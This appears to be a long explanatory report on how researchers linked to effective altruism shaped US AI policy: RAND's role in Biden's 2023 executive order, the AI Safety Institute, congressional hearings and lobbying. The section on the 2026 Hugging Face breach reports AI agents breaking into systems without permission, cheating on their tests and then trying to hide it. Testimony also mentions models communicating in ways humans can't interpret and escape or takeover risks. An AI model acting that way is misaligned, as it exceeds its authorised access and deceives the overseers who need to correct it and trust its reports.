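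Companies above the threshold had to describe their training plans, who held the model's weights, and how they protected the weights and the training process against theft. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Until NIST, the national standards agency, published guidance, these had to include the results of any tests on biological weapons, hacking, influencing events and self-replication. Anyone who acquired a cluster above the limit had to report its location and computing power. But Section 4.2, which set these rules, gave the government no power to stop a training run or block a release.

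A president needs a statute's authority to impose duties on private companies by executive order. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, described as a Cold War-era law that gives presidents powers to ensure national defence. The act has long allowed the government to demand information from industries that matter to defence, so it was a more natural basis for reporting requirements than it would have been for licensing. Whether Congress meant it to cover AI models is open to argument.

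A separate rule, for foreigners who rent American cloud computing to train large models, relied on different powers. Biden told Congress in *House Document 118-75* that the rule responded to the national emergency that President Obama declared in 2015 over malicious cyber activity.

### What Politico reported, and how RAND replied

In December 2023 Bordelon, the Politico reporter who had written about the Horizon fellows, published an article based on a recording of an internal RAND meeting. In the recording, made a few days before Biden signed the order, Matheny told staff that RAND had helped with it. He apparently made his remark about export controls at the same meeting. According to Cruz's 2024 letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee published, Politico found that Alstott and colleagues had provided "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in Section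 4.

Some retellings went further, including DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023), which describes RAND as "drafting the final documents". Nothing in the other accounts supports that, and White House staff normally control the final text of an order.

RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, told Politico that the organisation researches important topics and shares its analysis with policymakers. RAND said it had made initial recommendations for some of the provisions, which Cruz described as an attempt to minimise its work. An AI researcher who spoke to Politico thought that making the initial recommendations was the real problem. According to Liberty Nation, a partisan conservative site, the researcher distinguished technical assistance, in which a think tank helps officials write down their own priorities, from an "influence operation",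 in which it proposes the key provisions itself.

Sella Nevo, who directs a RAND centre on biological threats and emerging technologies, found Politico's tone conspiratorial. He told VentureBeat that advising policymakers "is literally what we do." He said neither he nor his centre was directly involved in the order or even knew about it. He also pointed out that leading AI companies had promised the White House months earlier to protect their models' weights, so officials didn't need RAND to suggest the subject.

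Nevo said of the EA connections that effective altruists had until recently been one of the main groups working on AI safety and security, and that anyone with long experience in the field had probably come across them. This fairly explains why so many names overlap, but it also implies that officials who wanted experienced advice on these risks would often have got it from people who knew the movement.

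### Is it normal for a think tank to supply drafts?

Companies, unions and advocacy groups regularly send officials proposed wording, and officials with a deadline use what is helpful. RAND has a stronger claim than most to this role because it has advised the government for 75 years and manages four federally funded research centres. The government also needed help. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, who had worked on AI at the Pentagon, told the September hearing that there was "a dramatic shortage of AI talent" in government.

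The researcher's distinction between assisting and proposing is hard to apply because officials often know roughly what they want and ask an outsider to suggest how to achieve it. It isn't clear from public accounts who acted first in this case. Alstott and Matheny had worked for the same White House only about a year earlier, so they may have known what their former colleagues wanted.

A more practical objection is that readers of the finished order couldn't tell that RAND had contributed, or whether government contracts or Open Philanthropy's gifts had paid for the work. RAND's stated policy, which Alstott attached to his testimony, is to disclose who funds its published research, but that doesn't cover a draft sent to a White House office. The public accounts still don't show which source paid. RAND could have made this clear by listing the provisions it worked on and the money it used.

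### The six recommendations beside the order

Cruz wrote that the order "captures all six" of Alstott's recommendations. His letter cites the testimony and the order but doesn't compare them point by point.

| Alstott's recommendation | What Section 4 contains | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Report clusters of more than about 10,000 advanced chips, secure them, and check who uses them for very large runs | Owners report clusters, but only from roughly 100,000 H100-class chips. Commerce proposes checks on foreign cloud customers. No security standard for clusters | Close on reporting, partial on customers, none on security |
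| Make developers of models above 10^26 operations protect them from theft | The same threshold. Developers must report their protections but needn't have any | Same number, weaker duty |
| Independent assessment before, during and after training, and a way to hold back unsafe models | Developers report their own test results, and NIST writes guidelines for testing. No independent review and no power to hold a model back | Weak |
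| A safe harbour in which companies and government share safety problems | No safe harbour. A new advisory board gives the Homeland Security secretary advice and information on AI incidents | Very weak |
| Customer checks by sellers of gene synthesis services and machines | A framework that encourages suppliers to screen customers | Partial |
| Mandatory screening of synthetic genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | The framework encourages suppliers to screen orders. Federally funded researchers must buy from suppliers that follow it. No set length | Close in aim, narrower in force |

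Cruz is right that the order and the testimony cover much the same ground. Section 4 clearly covers five of the six subjects and touches lightly on the sixth, but it doesn't contain any of the recommendations in full. Where Alstott wanted companies to meet a standard, the order usually required them to report what they were doing, or used federal research money as an incentive.

The biggest omission from the order is the independent assessment. Alstott compared it to the federal review of rocket launches, and it was the only recommendation that would have let officials stop a company from releasing a model. Its absence doesn't prove that the White House resisted RAND, because Biden probably couldn't have created a licensing system without a new statute, and RAND's drafts may never have included one. The drafts aren't public, so outsiders can't compare them with the final text.

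The number 10^26 is the best textual evidence of a common source, because both documents use it as the threshold for the most advanced models. Alstott may have suggested it to the White House, or he may have told senators about a figure that officials were already considering. Other people could also have chosen it independently, since it is a round number just above the training compute of the largest systems of the time.

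RAND's part in the order is the best-documented case of the effective altruism network affecting the text of a federal policy. RAND, which had Open Philanthropy money, had access to the people writing the order and gave them wording, and much of Section 4 resembles what its expert had publicly proposed. The record doesn't show what the order would have contained without RAND. The companies' earlier promises suggest that it would have addressed testing and security anyway. Specialist advice is more likely to have affected the thresholds and the reports on computing clusters.

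Cruz gave RAND until 27 September 2024 to explain its role in detail and to name everyone who had worked on the order. By then he had tried to cancel the order through legislation. Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO* (2024) reported that the Senate Commerce Committee voted 14–12 along party lines that July to block his amendment.

### The institute and the planned grant to RAND

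Biden directed NIST to write guidelines for testing AI, and in November 2023 the Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST to help with that work. The institute could test models and publish advice, but it could not force companies to do anything. It also planned to pay outside researchers.

Leaders of the House Science Committee were worried about those payments. On 14 December, the same week as Politico's article on RAND, the committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, wrote to NIST's director with four colleagues. They complained that AI safety findings were "often self-referential" and hadn't benefited from outside experts' criticism. They feared that NIST might pay for tests that didn't measure what they were supposed to, or for work that companies kept secret, and they asked for a briefing on how it would choose recipients.

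Politico reported that the complaint in the letter arose from a possible grant to RAND for which NIST had announced no competition. VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* repeats this and calls the grant "potential". Neither outlet says that NIST awarded it. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023), which quotes the letter at length, doesn't mention RAND.

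The worry was reasonable whether or not RAND got the money. RAND had helped write the part of the order that gave NIST its new work, and NIST was then apparently considering paying RAND to do some of it. An open competition would have shown whether RAND was the best choice or was favored for its connections.

The letter did not oppose the institute itself, and two months later three signatories, Lofgren, Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte, joined other members in asking for an extra $10 million to establish it, according to *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024), from Representative Stevens's office.

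### Paul Christiano's appointment

In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that NIST employees were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to a senior post at the institute. Staff reportedly feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. The article relied on two anonymous sources "with direct knowledge of the situation" and didn't say whether they worked at NIST. They said the choice had come directly from Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, and one said the department had rushed the hiring. Ars Technica, in a passage quoted on Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, called the report controversial and treated the staff opposition as a rumour.

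Raimondo announced the appointment in April. As head of AI safety, Christiano would design and run tests of the most advanced models, focusing on abilities relevant to national security. According to the Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, he had led a team at OpenAI, where he pioneered a way of training language models on people's feedback. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems in line with human interests. He also started a project to test companies' models from outside, and it became the organisation METR.

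Few people had done more of the work the job required. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a group that has received money from Horizon, called him "extremely qualified" for the order's tasks on chemical, biological and nuclear threats. But Kaushik sympathised with the staff. NIST is known for careful measurement of things that already exist, and the institute would test for "hypothetical risks". He thought the Commerce Department had to make sure new appointees stuck to NIST's methods.

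Other critics focused on Christiano's forecasts. Paul Winfree, a budget official in Trump's first term, quoted him as seeing a 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI takeover that leaves most people dead. The Federalist's *Biden’s AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation*, a hostile opinion piece, attributed to him the belief that the odds of AI causing human extinction are "50/50". The two claims are very different, since a takeover in which most people die isn't extinction, and the critics didn't try to reconcile them.

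Christiano's clearest link to effective altruism is a shared concern about AI catastrophe. His official biography lists no job at any of the movement's organisations, although VentureBeat describes him as known for his ties to it. His views might have affected which dangers he chose to test for, but they would have had less effect on the results if he published his methods and let others repeat the tests. The other new appointees had quite different interests. They included Adam Russell, an anthropologist who had run military and intelligence research programmes, and Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist who co-directed the university's centre on philanthropy.

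### A body without a statute

In National Review's *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency*, Winfree argued that Congress had never created the institute or appropriated any money for it, and that the administration had instead diverted $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to government computer systems. He also suspected that the institute was benefiting from $337 million meant for rural broadband, but he didn't explain how the money would have reached it.

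The $10 million is easier to confirm. Nihill and Alder (2024), in *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*, reported in July that the Technology Modernization Fund was giving the Commerce and Energy departments a combined $13.8 million, some of it for the institute. The claim that Congress provided nothing is more doubtful. In March, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer announced that NIST would receive up to $10 million to establish the institute. "Up to" often means that an agency may use part of its existing budget, so Winfree may have been right that there was no new money but wrong to imply that Congress hadn't approved the purpose.

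He also overstated the institute's power. NIST already had legal authority to do research and publish voluntary standards, and Congress doesn't have to approve each new office inside an agency. The institute did not regulate companies, which took part by choice. The Commerce Department was responsible for the reporting requirement, which relied on the Defense Production Act.

In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), Cruz also complained that the administration had agreed with Britain to align their AI testing methods without explicit direction from Congress, and had not given Congress the agreement. Agencies often make such arrangements, but it is hard for lawmakers to oversee them without seeing the terms.

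The lack of a statute mattered most for the institute's survival. The bill that Cruz tried and failed to amend in July 2024 would have written the institute into law, and by that autumn AI companies were urging Congress to do so. Congress had passed no such law when Trump took office, so his officials were free to reshape the institute.

### What survived the order

Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reporting duty. The institute continued, but in February it looked likely to lose much of its workforce. The administration was dismissing probationary federal employees, who made up most of the institute's staff, Fortune (2025) reported. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argued that abolishing the institute "would do nothing to make U.S. AI companies more competitive".

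In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST. The new centre kept testing advanced models in partnership with leading companies, compared Chinese models with American ones, and published the security flaws it found in them. This work suited the administration's rivalry with China and made the centre easier for Republicans to defend. The *CAISI Letter* (June 2026), from Republican Senator Budd's office, praised CAISI as a "trusted resource" for American AI companies.

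That same month *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in the centre as national security concerns grew. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, has criticised a later executive order on testing the cyber abilities of advanced models. The order gives the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, only a consultative role in developing a classified testing process. The Treasury appears to take the lead, and the Brennan Center thinks the Treasury lacks the expertise. CAISI has also lost its director, Chris Fall, and the head of NIST is now acting director.

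Two of the ideas Alstott took to the Senate have outlasted the 2023 order. California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models applies to those trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold Biden's order set. Trump also kept the government involved in screening synthetic DNA. In a May 2025 order on the safety of biological research, he told the White House science office to revise or replace the screening framework Biden's officials had written.

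## What did these researchers tell Congress, and did it act?

Trump could cancel the 2023 order with a signature because Congress had never put its contents into law. Researchers linked to effective altruism had been asking Congress for rules on advanced AI since before Biden signed the order, and they testified at at least nine hearings between February 2023 and September 2026. By December 2026 Congress had given the federal testing body a little money but had not passed a law requiring AI developers to get licenses, test their models or report accidents.

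### The hearings

The table lists the main hearings, with each witness's documented link to the movement at the time.

| Date | Committee | Witness | Link | Main message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2023 | House Intelligence | Jason Matheny, RAND | Shared ideas; earlier money through CSET | Warned about AI and synthetic biology |
| 8 March 2023 | Senate Homeland Security | Matheny | Same | Consider a regulatory framework; track AI chips |
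| 19 April 2023 | Senate Armed Services, cybersecurity subcommittee | Matheny | Money; shared ideas | Warned about AI-designed cyber and biological weapons |
| 22 June 2023 | House Science | Matheny; Dewey Murdick, CSET | Money (both); shared ideas (Matheny) | Matheny: report large training runs, test models before release, fund NIST |
| 25 July 2023 | Senate Judiciary, privacy and technology subcommittee | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Money (investment); past advisory work; shared ideas | Make models pass safety tests before release |
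| 19 September 2023 | Senate Homeland Security, emerging threats subcommittee | Jeff Alstott, RAND; Murdick | Money | Alstott: independent assessment, with power to hold models back |
| 17 September 2024 | Senate Judiciary, privacy and technology subcommittee | Helen Toner, CSET | Money; past employment | Disclosure rules, licensed auditors, whistleblower protection |
| 22 April 2026 | Senate Judiciary | Toner | Same | Stop Chinese firms copying American models |
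| 30 September 2026 | Senate Homeland Security, disaster management subcommittee | Chris Painter, METR; Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo Research; Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | At least shared ideas | Publish incidents; evaluate models independently throughout development |

Matheny spoke four times in under four months. Open Philanthropy's first recorded gift to RAND came in April 2023, so it can't explain the first two appearances. In *RAND President and CEO Presenting to House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) named AI and synthetic biology as the two threats he wanted members to think about.

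Matheny's requests in March were mild. *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny, 2023) listed eight steps for security agencies. He suggested that the government "consider" a regulatory framework and consider tracking where high-performance chips go and what their owners use them for. He also wanted more short-term federal appointments for AI experts from the private sector, an idea close to the loan arrangement he had used to bring Ben Buchanan into the White House. The U.S. Senate's official record, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), lists another witness, Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who later became one of the network's sharpest critics.

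In April Senator Rounds asked about an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. Matheny replied that it would be very difficult to broker a verifiable international pause, Defense Daily reported. The Future of Life Institute had also received money from Open Philanthropy, so two of the funder's grantees were giving senators different advice.

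By June Matheny was much more specific. In *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), he told the House Science Committee that companies should have to report clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, training runs of more than 10^26 operations and models with more than 100 billion parameters. He also asked for research into controls built into chips that would prevent anyone from training a large model without safeguards. Matheny, RAND's president, had published the 10^26 figure four months before Biden's order used it. The cluster threshold rose from 1,000 chips in June to 10,000 in Alstott's September testimony and the equivalent of about 100,000 in the order.

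Murdick testified beside him that day. The other witnesses were an investor, a Harvard fellow who works on responsible AI, and Clement Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code and models (Hendrix, 2023).

### Amodei's case for mandatory tests

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) sorted AI's risks by when he expected them. Bias, privacy loss and misinformation were already present. He thought that within two or three years AI might help people cause large-scale destruction, above all with biological weapons. He placed autonomous systems that escape human control last, and suggested that Congress prepare for them by dealing with the nearer dangers first.

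His forecast relied on three growth rates. The number of chips used to train a model was rising two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Multiplying the low estimates gives combined growth of nearly 6 times a year, and multiplying the high ones gives 20 times.

Growth like that makes rapid improvement likely, but it doesn't show that a model will be able to help someone make a particular pathogen. Amodei's evidence for that was a six-month study by Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts. They found that existing models could supply some of the steps that textbooks and Google don't cover, though "incompletely and unreliably". He described the study only in outline and offered senators private briefings, so the public couldn't check it.

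Amodei also noted that Matheny had raised similar concerns in March, and Alstott's September statement built on Matheny's June testimony. A senator who heard all three might have taken their warnings as independent, although the witnesses were partly relying on one another.

Amodei proposed requiring new models to pass safety tests during training and again before release, with NIST overseeing the process. He told senators that this might substantially slow AI development and that a slowdown might be necessary.

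### Licences, and a draft that stayed private

Amodei did not ask for licensing, under which a company needs the government's permission to work on advanced AI. A month earlier Jack Clark, another Anthropic founder, had written that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". But requiring a model to pass an official test before release is closer to licensing than Clark's remark suggests, because it gives the government a veto over the product, though not over who may try to build one.

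Some EA-linked researchers did want licences, but they mostly argued for them outside hearings. Bordelon reported that Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal on 19 April 2023 to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations that eBay's founder set up. Alstott wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He said it was not a RAND report and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said the document wasn't final.

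Bordelon also wrote that Matheny had recommended licensing to the House Science Committee. Matheny's written statement from June doesn't mention licences, so he may have raised the idea when answering questions. Paul Scharre of CNAS, whose work Open Philanthropy had funded in 2020, also supported licensing.

Alstott's draft could have mattered more than any of the testimony, because staffers write the bills. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework with a licensing scheme that September, but the draft isn't public, and nobody has shown that their offices received it.

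The senators had also heard the idea from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who backed licensing requirements before their subcommittee in May 2023, as CNAS (2023) noted the next day. The witnesses at the two senators' 12 September hearing on AI rules were a Boston University law professor, Nvidia's chief scientist and Microsoft's vice chair, according to Tech Policy Press. None of the three has a documented link to effective altruism.

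### The closed forums of 2023

Schumer thought ordinary hearings were too slow for AI. From September to December 2023, he, Heinrich, Rounds and Young instead held nine "AI Insight Forums", where invited guests spoke privately with senators. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, reconstructed the guest lists and discussions using information from participants.

The eighth forum, on 6 December, was about "doomsday scenarios". Of its 17 guests, seven came from companies or investment firms, four from universities, and four from think tanks and research nonprofits. The other two came from the AFL-CIO union federation and an advocacy group called Fidutam.

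Open Philanthropy or Moskovitz had put money into at least five of the guests' organisations, including CSET, Anthropic and OpenAI, which received a $30 million grant in 2017. Open Philanthropy had also funded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded and Malo Bourgon ran, and the Berkeley research centre of Stuart Russell, a prominent AI professor. Russell and Yoshua Bengio, another well-known AI professor, had both signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Under the broadest test, that makes at least six people. Schumer had also invited Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng, who has long dismissed talk of extinction, and several people who study present harms, so the guest list does not look stacked in the movement's favour.

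Schumer framed the discussion in the movement's vocabulary. He opened by giving each guest up to thirty seconds to state their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)", the probabilities of a terrible or a wonderful outcome from AI as capable as people. Bourgon's p(doom) was in double digits. Russell refused to give one because he thinks the outcome depends on what people decide. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, compared the risk to that of physicists creating a black hole in a particle accelerator.

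Russell noticed that the guests who said zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. The pattern doesn't always hold, since Amodei has a very large financial interest and has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. Guests also argued over whether people who warn of disaster secretly want rules that protect the leading companies. They told Miller that the room quickly rejected that idea, but OpenAI and Anthropic were both represented there, so the rejection is weak evidence.

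*Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, published by Senator Schumer's office, lists statements from 15 of the 17 guests. It has none from the AFL-CIO's Amanda Ballantyne or from CSET's Huey-Meei Chang, whose employer depended more on Open Philanthropy than any other guest's did. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Omaar urged policymakers to stay clear-eyed about grandiose claims, since people have often predicted that a new technology would destroy humanity.

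In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) concluded that AI posed both immediate and long-term risks and that competition among open-source developers might help make it safer. Many people who worry about AI catastrophe would dispute the open-source point, because nobody can recall a model once it is public.

At other forums, EA-linked funding had little to do with warnings of AI catastrophe. The head of the Foundation for American Innovation, then an Open Philanthropy grantee, attended the session on transparency and copyright. A CSET fellow and two people from CNAS attended the one on national security, where the guests discussed China, procurement and military adoption of AI. Miller thought the national security session was perhaps the least balanced of the nine because the technology and defence industries dominated it.

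In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) blame the closed forums for some of what followed. They lead the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group, and had asked Schumer in June 2023 to hold public hearings. They argue that the forums gave executives extraordinary access and left voters without any understanding of why Congress should act. They are right that the record is poor, but it's doubtful that openness would have produced a law, because the many public hearings before and since haven't.

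### What witnesses must say about their funding

Members of Congress would learn little from the required forms about who paid for a witness's work. The House requires witnesses from outside government to submit a CV and to disclose federal grants and contracts, as well as payments from foreign governments, that relate to the hearing and date from the previous three years. They must also say whether they are a director, officer or adviser of an organisation with an interest in the subject. The Senate has no equivalent chamber-wide rule and leaves the matter to its committees.

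Neither chamber's general rules require witnesses to disclose a grant from an American foundation. Before Matheny's June 2023 appearance, RAND would have had to tell the House about relevant work for the Pentagon, but not about Open Philanthropy's April gift for AI work. Neither his written statement nor Alstott's names a funder. RAND's promise to disclose its funders doesn't apply to testimony, which "is not a research publication", according to a footnote in both statements. Toner told senators about her work at CSET and her time on OpenAI's board, and said her views were her own. She did not mention Open Philanthropy, her former employer and CSET's main donor.

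None of these witnesses appears to have broken a rule, and the rules are no stricter for think tanks that take money from AI companies. But anyone can see from Amodei's job title what he stands to gain from AI policy, while senators can't identify a think tank's donors from its name. Adding private grants to the House form, and adopting the same form in the Senate, would fix most of this problem.

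### From requests to bills

Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 framework came closest to what the researchers wanted, but Congress never passed it. Under the framework, an independent body would have licensed developers of advanced AI. To keep a licence, a developer would have needed programmes for testing models and reporting incidents.

Schumer's group was less ambitious. After the last forum, Rounds said the four senators were considering "five or six" bills, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023). In May 2024 they instead published a roadmap that recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI and safeguards, and mostly left the rules to the committees. Congress has done little to follow up, according to an Associated Press report in Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

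| Request | Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | Senate roadmap, 2024 | Great American AI Act draft, 2026 | Federal law by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Yes | No | No sign of it | None |
| Mandatory testing | Condition of a licence | Committees to work out when to require it | Probably companies' own safety plans, as in state laws | None |
| Incident reporting | Condition of a licence | Committees to consider a centre for sharing information | Probably, as in California's law | None |
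| Money for the federal testing body | Not a spending plan | Yes | Yes | Up to $10 million in 2024 |

The entries marked "probably" are inferences from Leicht's description of the draft as a federal version of the most ambitious state laws. Those laws largely require companies to write a safety plan and follow it, according to Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology. Amodei had asked for considerably more in 2023, when he wanted the government to hold every company to the same tests.

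Of the researchers' requests, Congress met only the one for NIST funding, and only in part. Matheny and Amodei had both asked for the money, but members of both parties on the House Science Committee had too, so the researchers can't take much of the credit.

In *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, Toner (2024) asked Congress to write the Commerce Department's new reporting requirements for advanced models into statute. Had Congress done so that autumn, Trump could not have ended them by revoking the executive order behind them in January 2025. She also praised the Blumenthal–Hawley framework and called for rules on disclosing incidents, a federal authority to license auditors and clearer liability.

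Toner's case relied more on what she had seen inside OpenAI than on the risk of extinction. She said that companies that believed their product might be extremely dangerous were basing the amount of safety work they did on launch dates. She thought her proposals would help with existing problems too. She also argued that China was far from overtaking the United States and that well-designed rules needn't slow American companies. The other witnesses included former employees of Google and OpenAI. Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight* reports that the panel agreed it wasn't too late to act.

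### After the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack when hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face's systems without permission. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated and published a report in August. In September, Hawley opened a Senate inquiry and cited the report in his letter to Altman, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). This is the clearest case in this section of EA-linked work affecting what Congress did.

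The Stanford Review, a conservative student publication, describes the report as part of a premeditated effort by effective altruists to win support for a slowdown. It points out that Ajeya Cotra, one of the report's authors, used to work at Coefficient Giving, and that the same funder is one of Redwood's largest donors. These links are real, but they don't show that anyone planned a campaign, and OpenAI itself has acknowledged the breach. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, made a more useful criticism. The investigators had only six days of supervised access, and they said they couldn't rule out errors in their AI-assisted analysis.

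Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing on 30 September. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reported that Altman declined to attend. Painter testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, that about 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and that roughly 700 took part in the attack. He said the agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and then spent days trying to hide it. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reported that Painter asked companies and the government to tell the public more about what models can do, how well safeguards work, and when agents misbehave.

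Hobbhahn wanted outside evaluators involved throughout a model's development and companies to keep models' reasoning readable to people. When Senator Ruben Gallego asked how far off models were from communicating in ways humans can't interpret, Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months," and said researchers had no reliable way to deal with it. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, warned that companies could soon put AI systems in charge of building their successors.

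Two of the five witnesses had no documented link to the movement. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, asked for strict liability, under which a company pays for serious harm even if nobody can prove it was careless. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security firm, wanted the government and utilities to share information better. Hawley was most interested in liability. In 2023 he and Blumenthal had already introduced a bill to deny AI companies the legal immunity that protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post.

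The senators disagreed about China. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said Beijing wouldn't pause if America did. Gallego doubted that a government with such tight control of the internet would let AI agents operate unchecked. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

OpenAI was asking for much the same things by then. In September it urged Congress to adopt testing standards, independent assessments and incident reporting for the most advanced models, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. Researchers can hardly claim these ideas as their own if the industry's largest company is also lobbying for them, though it may want very different details.

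Republican leaders were less keen. On 29 September, when Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies announced a voluntary safety accord, Speaker Mike Johnson offered "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Blumenthal dismissed the accord as unenforceable the next day.

The bill to watch is the FRONTIER Act, from Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, who also wrote the Great American AI Act draft. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Trahan is now rewriting the bill, perhaps without Obernolte. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, say that her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one and would expand incident reporting. Companies would also have to undergo audits and disclose more when they use AI to build new models with little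 human involvement. Kokotajlo warned the Senate about this use of AI in September, but by then 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the government to slow it.

In early December, Democrats still hadn't agreed on what a final bill should contain, according to the Associated Press story *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, published by WPXI. Independent evaluation and incident reporting were among the leading proposals, but lawmakers had not decided whether a federal law should override state ones. Owen Daniels of CSET suggested that Democrats look for common ground with the White House's March legislative framework, which covers child safety, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and teaching people to use AI.

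## How did the network turn to lobbying and elections?

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had already spent tens of millions of dollars on congressional elections by 2023, when Jason Matheny began warning Congress about AI. Bankman-Fried meets all four tests of a link to effective altruism because he worked briefly at the Centre for Effective Altruism, called himself an effective altruist, shared the movement's worry about global catastrophes and paid for much of its work.

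### Bankman-Fried and the Flynn campaign

Bankman-Fried gave about $5 million to groups supporting Joe Biden in 2020. For the 2022 elections he gave around $40 million in his own name, mostly to Democrats, while Ryan Salame, another FTX executive, gave more than $20 million to Republicans. AI was not the main focus of this political work. Bankman-Fried's brother Gabe, a former congressional aide, ran Guarding Against Pandemics, an advocacy group that unsuccessfully pressed Congress to spend tens of billions of dollars on preventing the next pandemic.

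The brothers' cause also had a candidate, Carrick Flynn, who co-wrote CSET's 2020 paper on China's dependence on imported chips. Flynn, who had never held office, ran for an open House seat in Oregon in 2022. Protect Our Future, a super PAC that Bankman-Fried financed, spent roughly $10 million supporting him in the Democratic primary. (A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates.) Flynn came second with about 13,000 votes, half as many as the winner, the state legislator Andrea Salinas. The super PAC had spent more than $700 for each vote he received. His rivals had made the money an issue, and voters could easily learn that a cryptocurrency billionaire was backing him.

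FTX collapsed that November, when customers tried to withdraw their deposits and the company couldn't pay. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Prosecutors said he had used customers' money for more than $100 million in political donations. They dropped a separate campaign finance charge because of the terms of his extradition from the Bahamas, but Salame pleaded guilty to making illegal contributions.

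Some AI safety groups had taken FTX money. Longview Philanthropy received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund, according to The Stanford Review, and the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, received about $6.5 million. The bankrupt company's lawyers later asked the center to account for that money. FTX's collapse also did lasting damage to the movement's reputation. Matsakis reported that by late 2023 Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, who had once organised student EA groups, was trying to distance himself from the movement. The collapse also removed the one large donor who had tied the movement's causes to elections. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had given heavily to Democrats since 2016, but mainly to defeat Donald Trump.

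### The lobbying groups

The next wave of advocacy was about AI, and its leaders mostly avoided the EA label. Four groups show how differently it went.

The Center for AI Safety, which counted Open Philanthropy among its funders, organised the 2023 public statement on the risk of extinction from AI and registered its first federal lobbyist that autumn. Its lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, is best known for officially co-sponsoring SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by state senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic dangers and take precautions. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The next year, Newsom signed Wiener's SB 53, a narrower bill that relied on disclosure.

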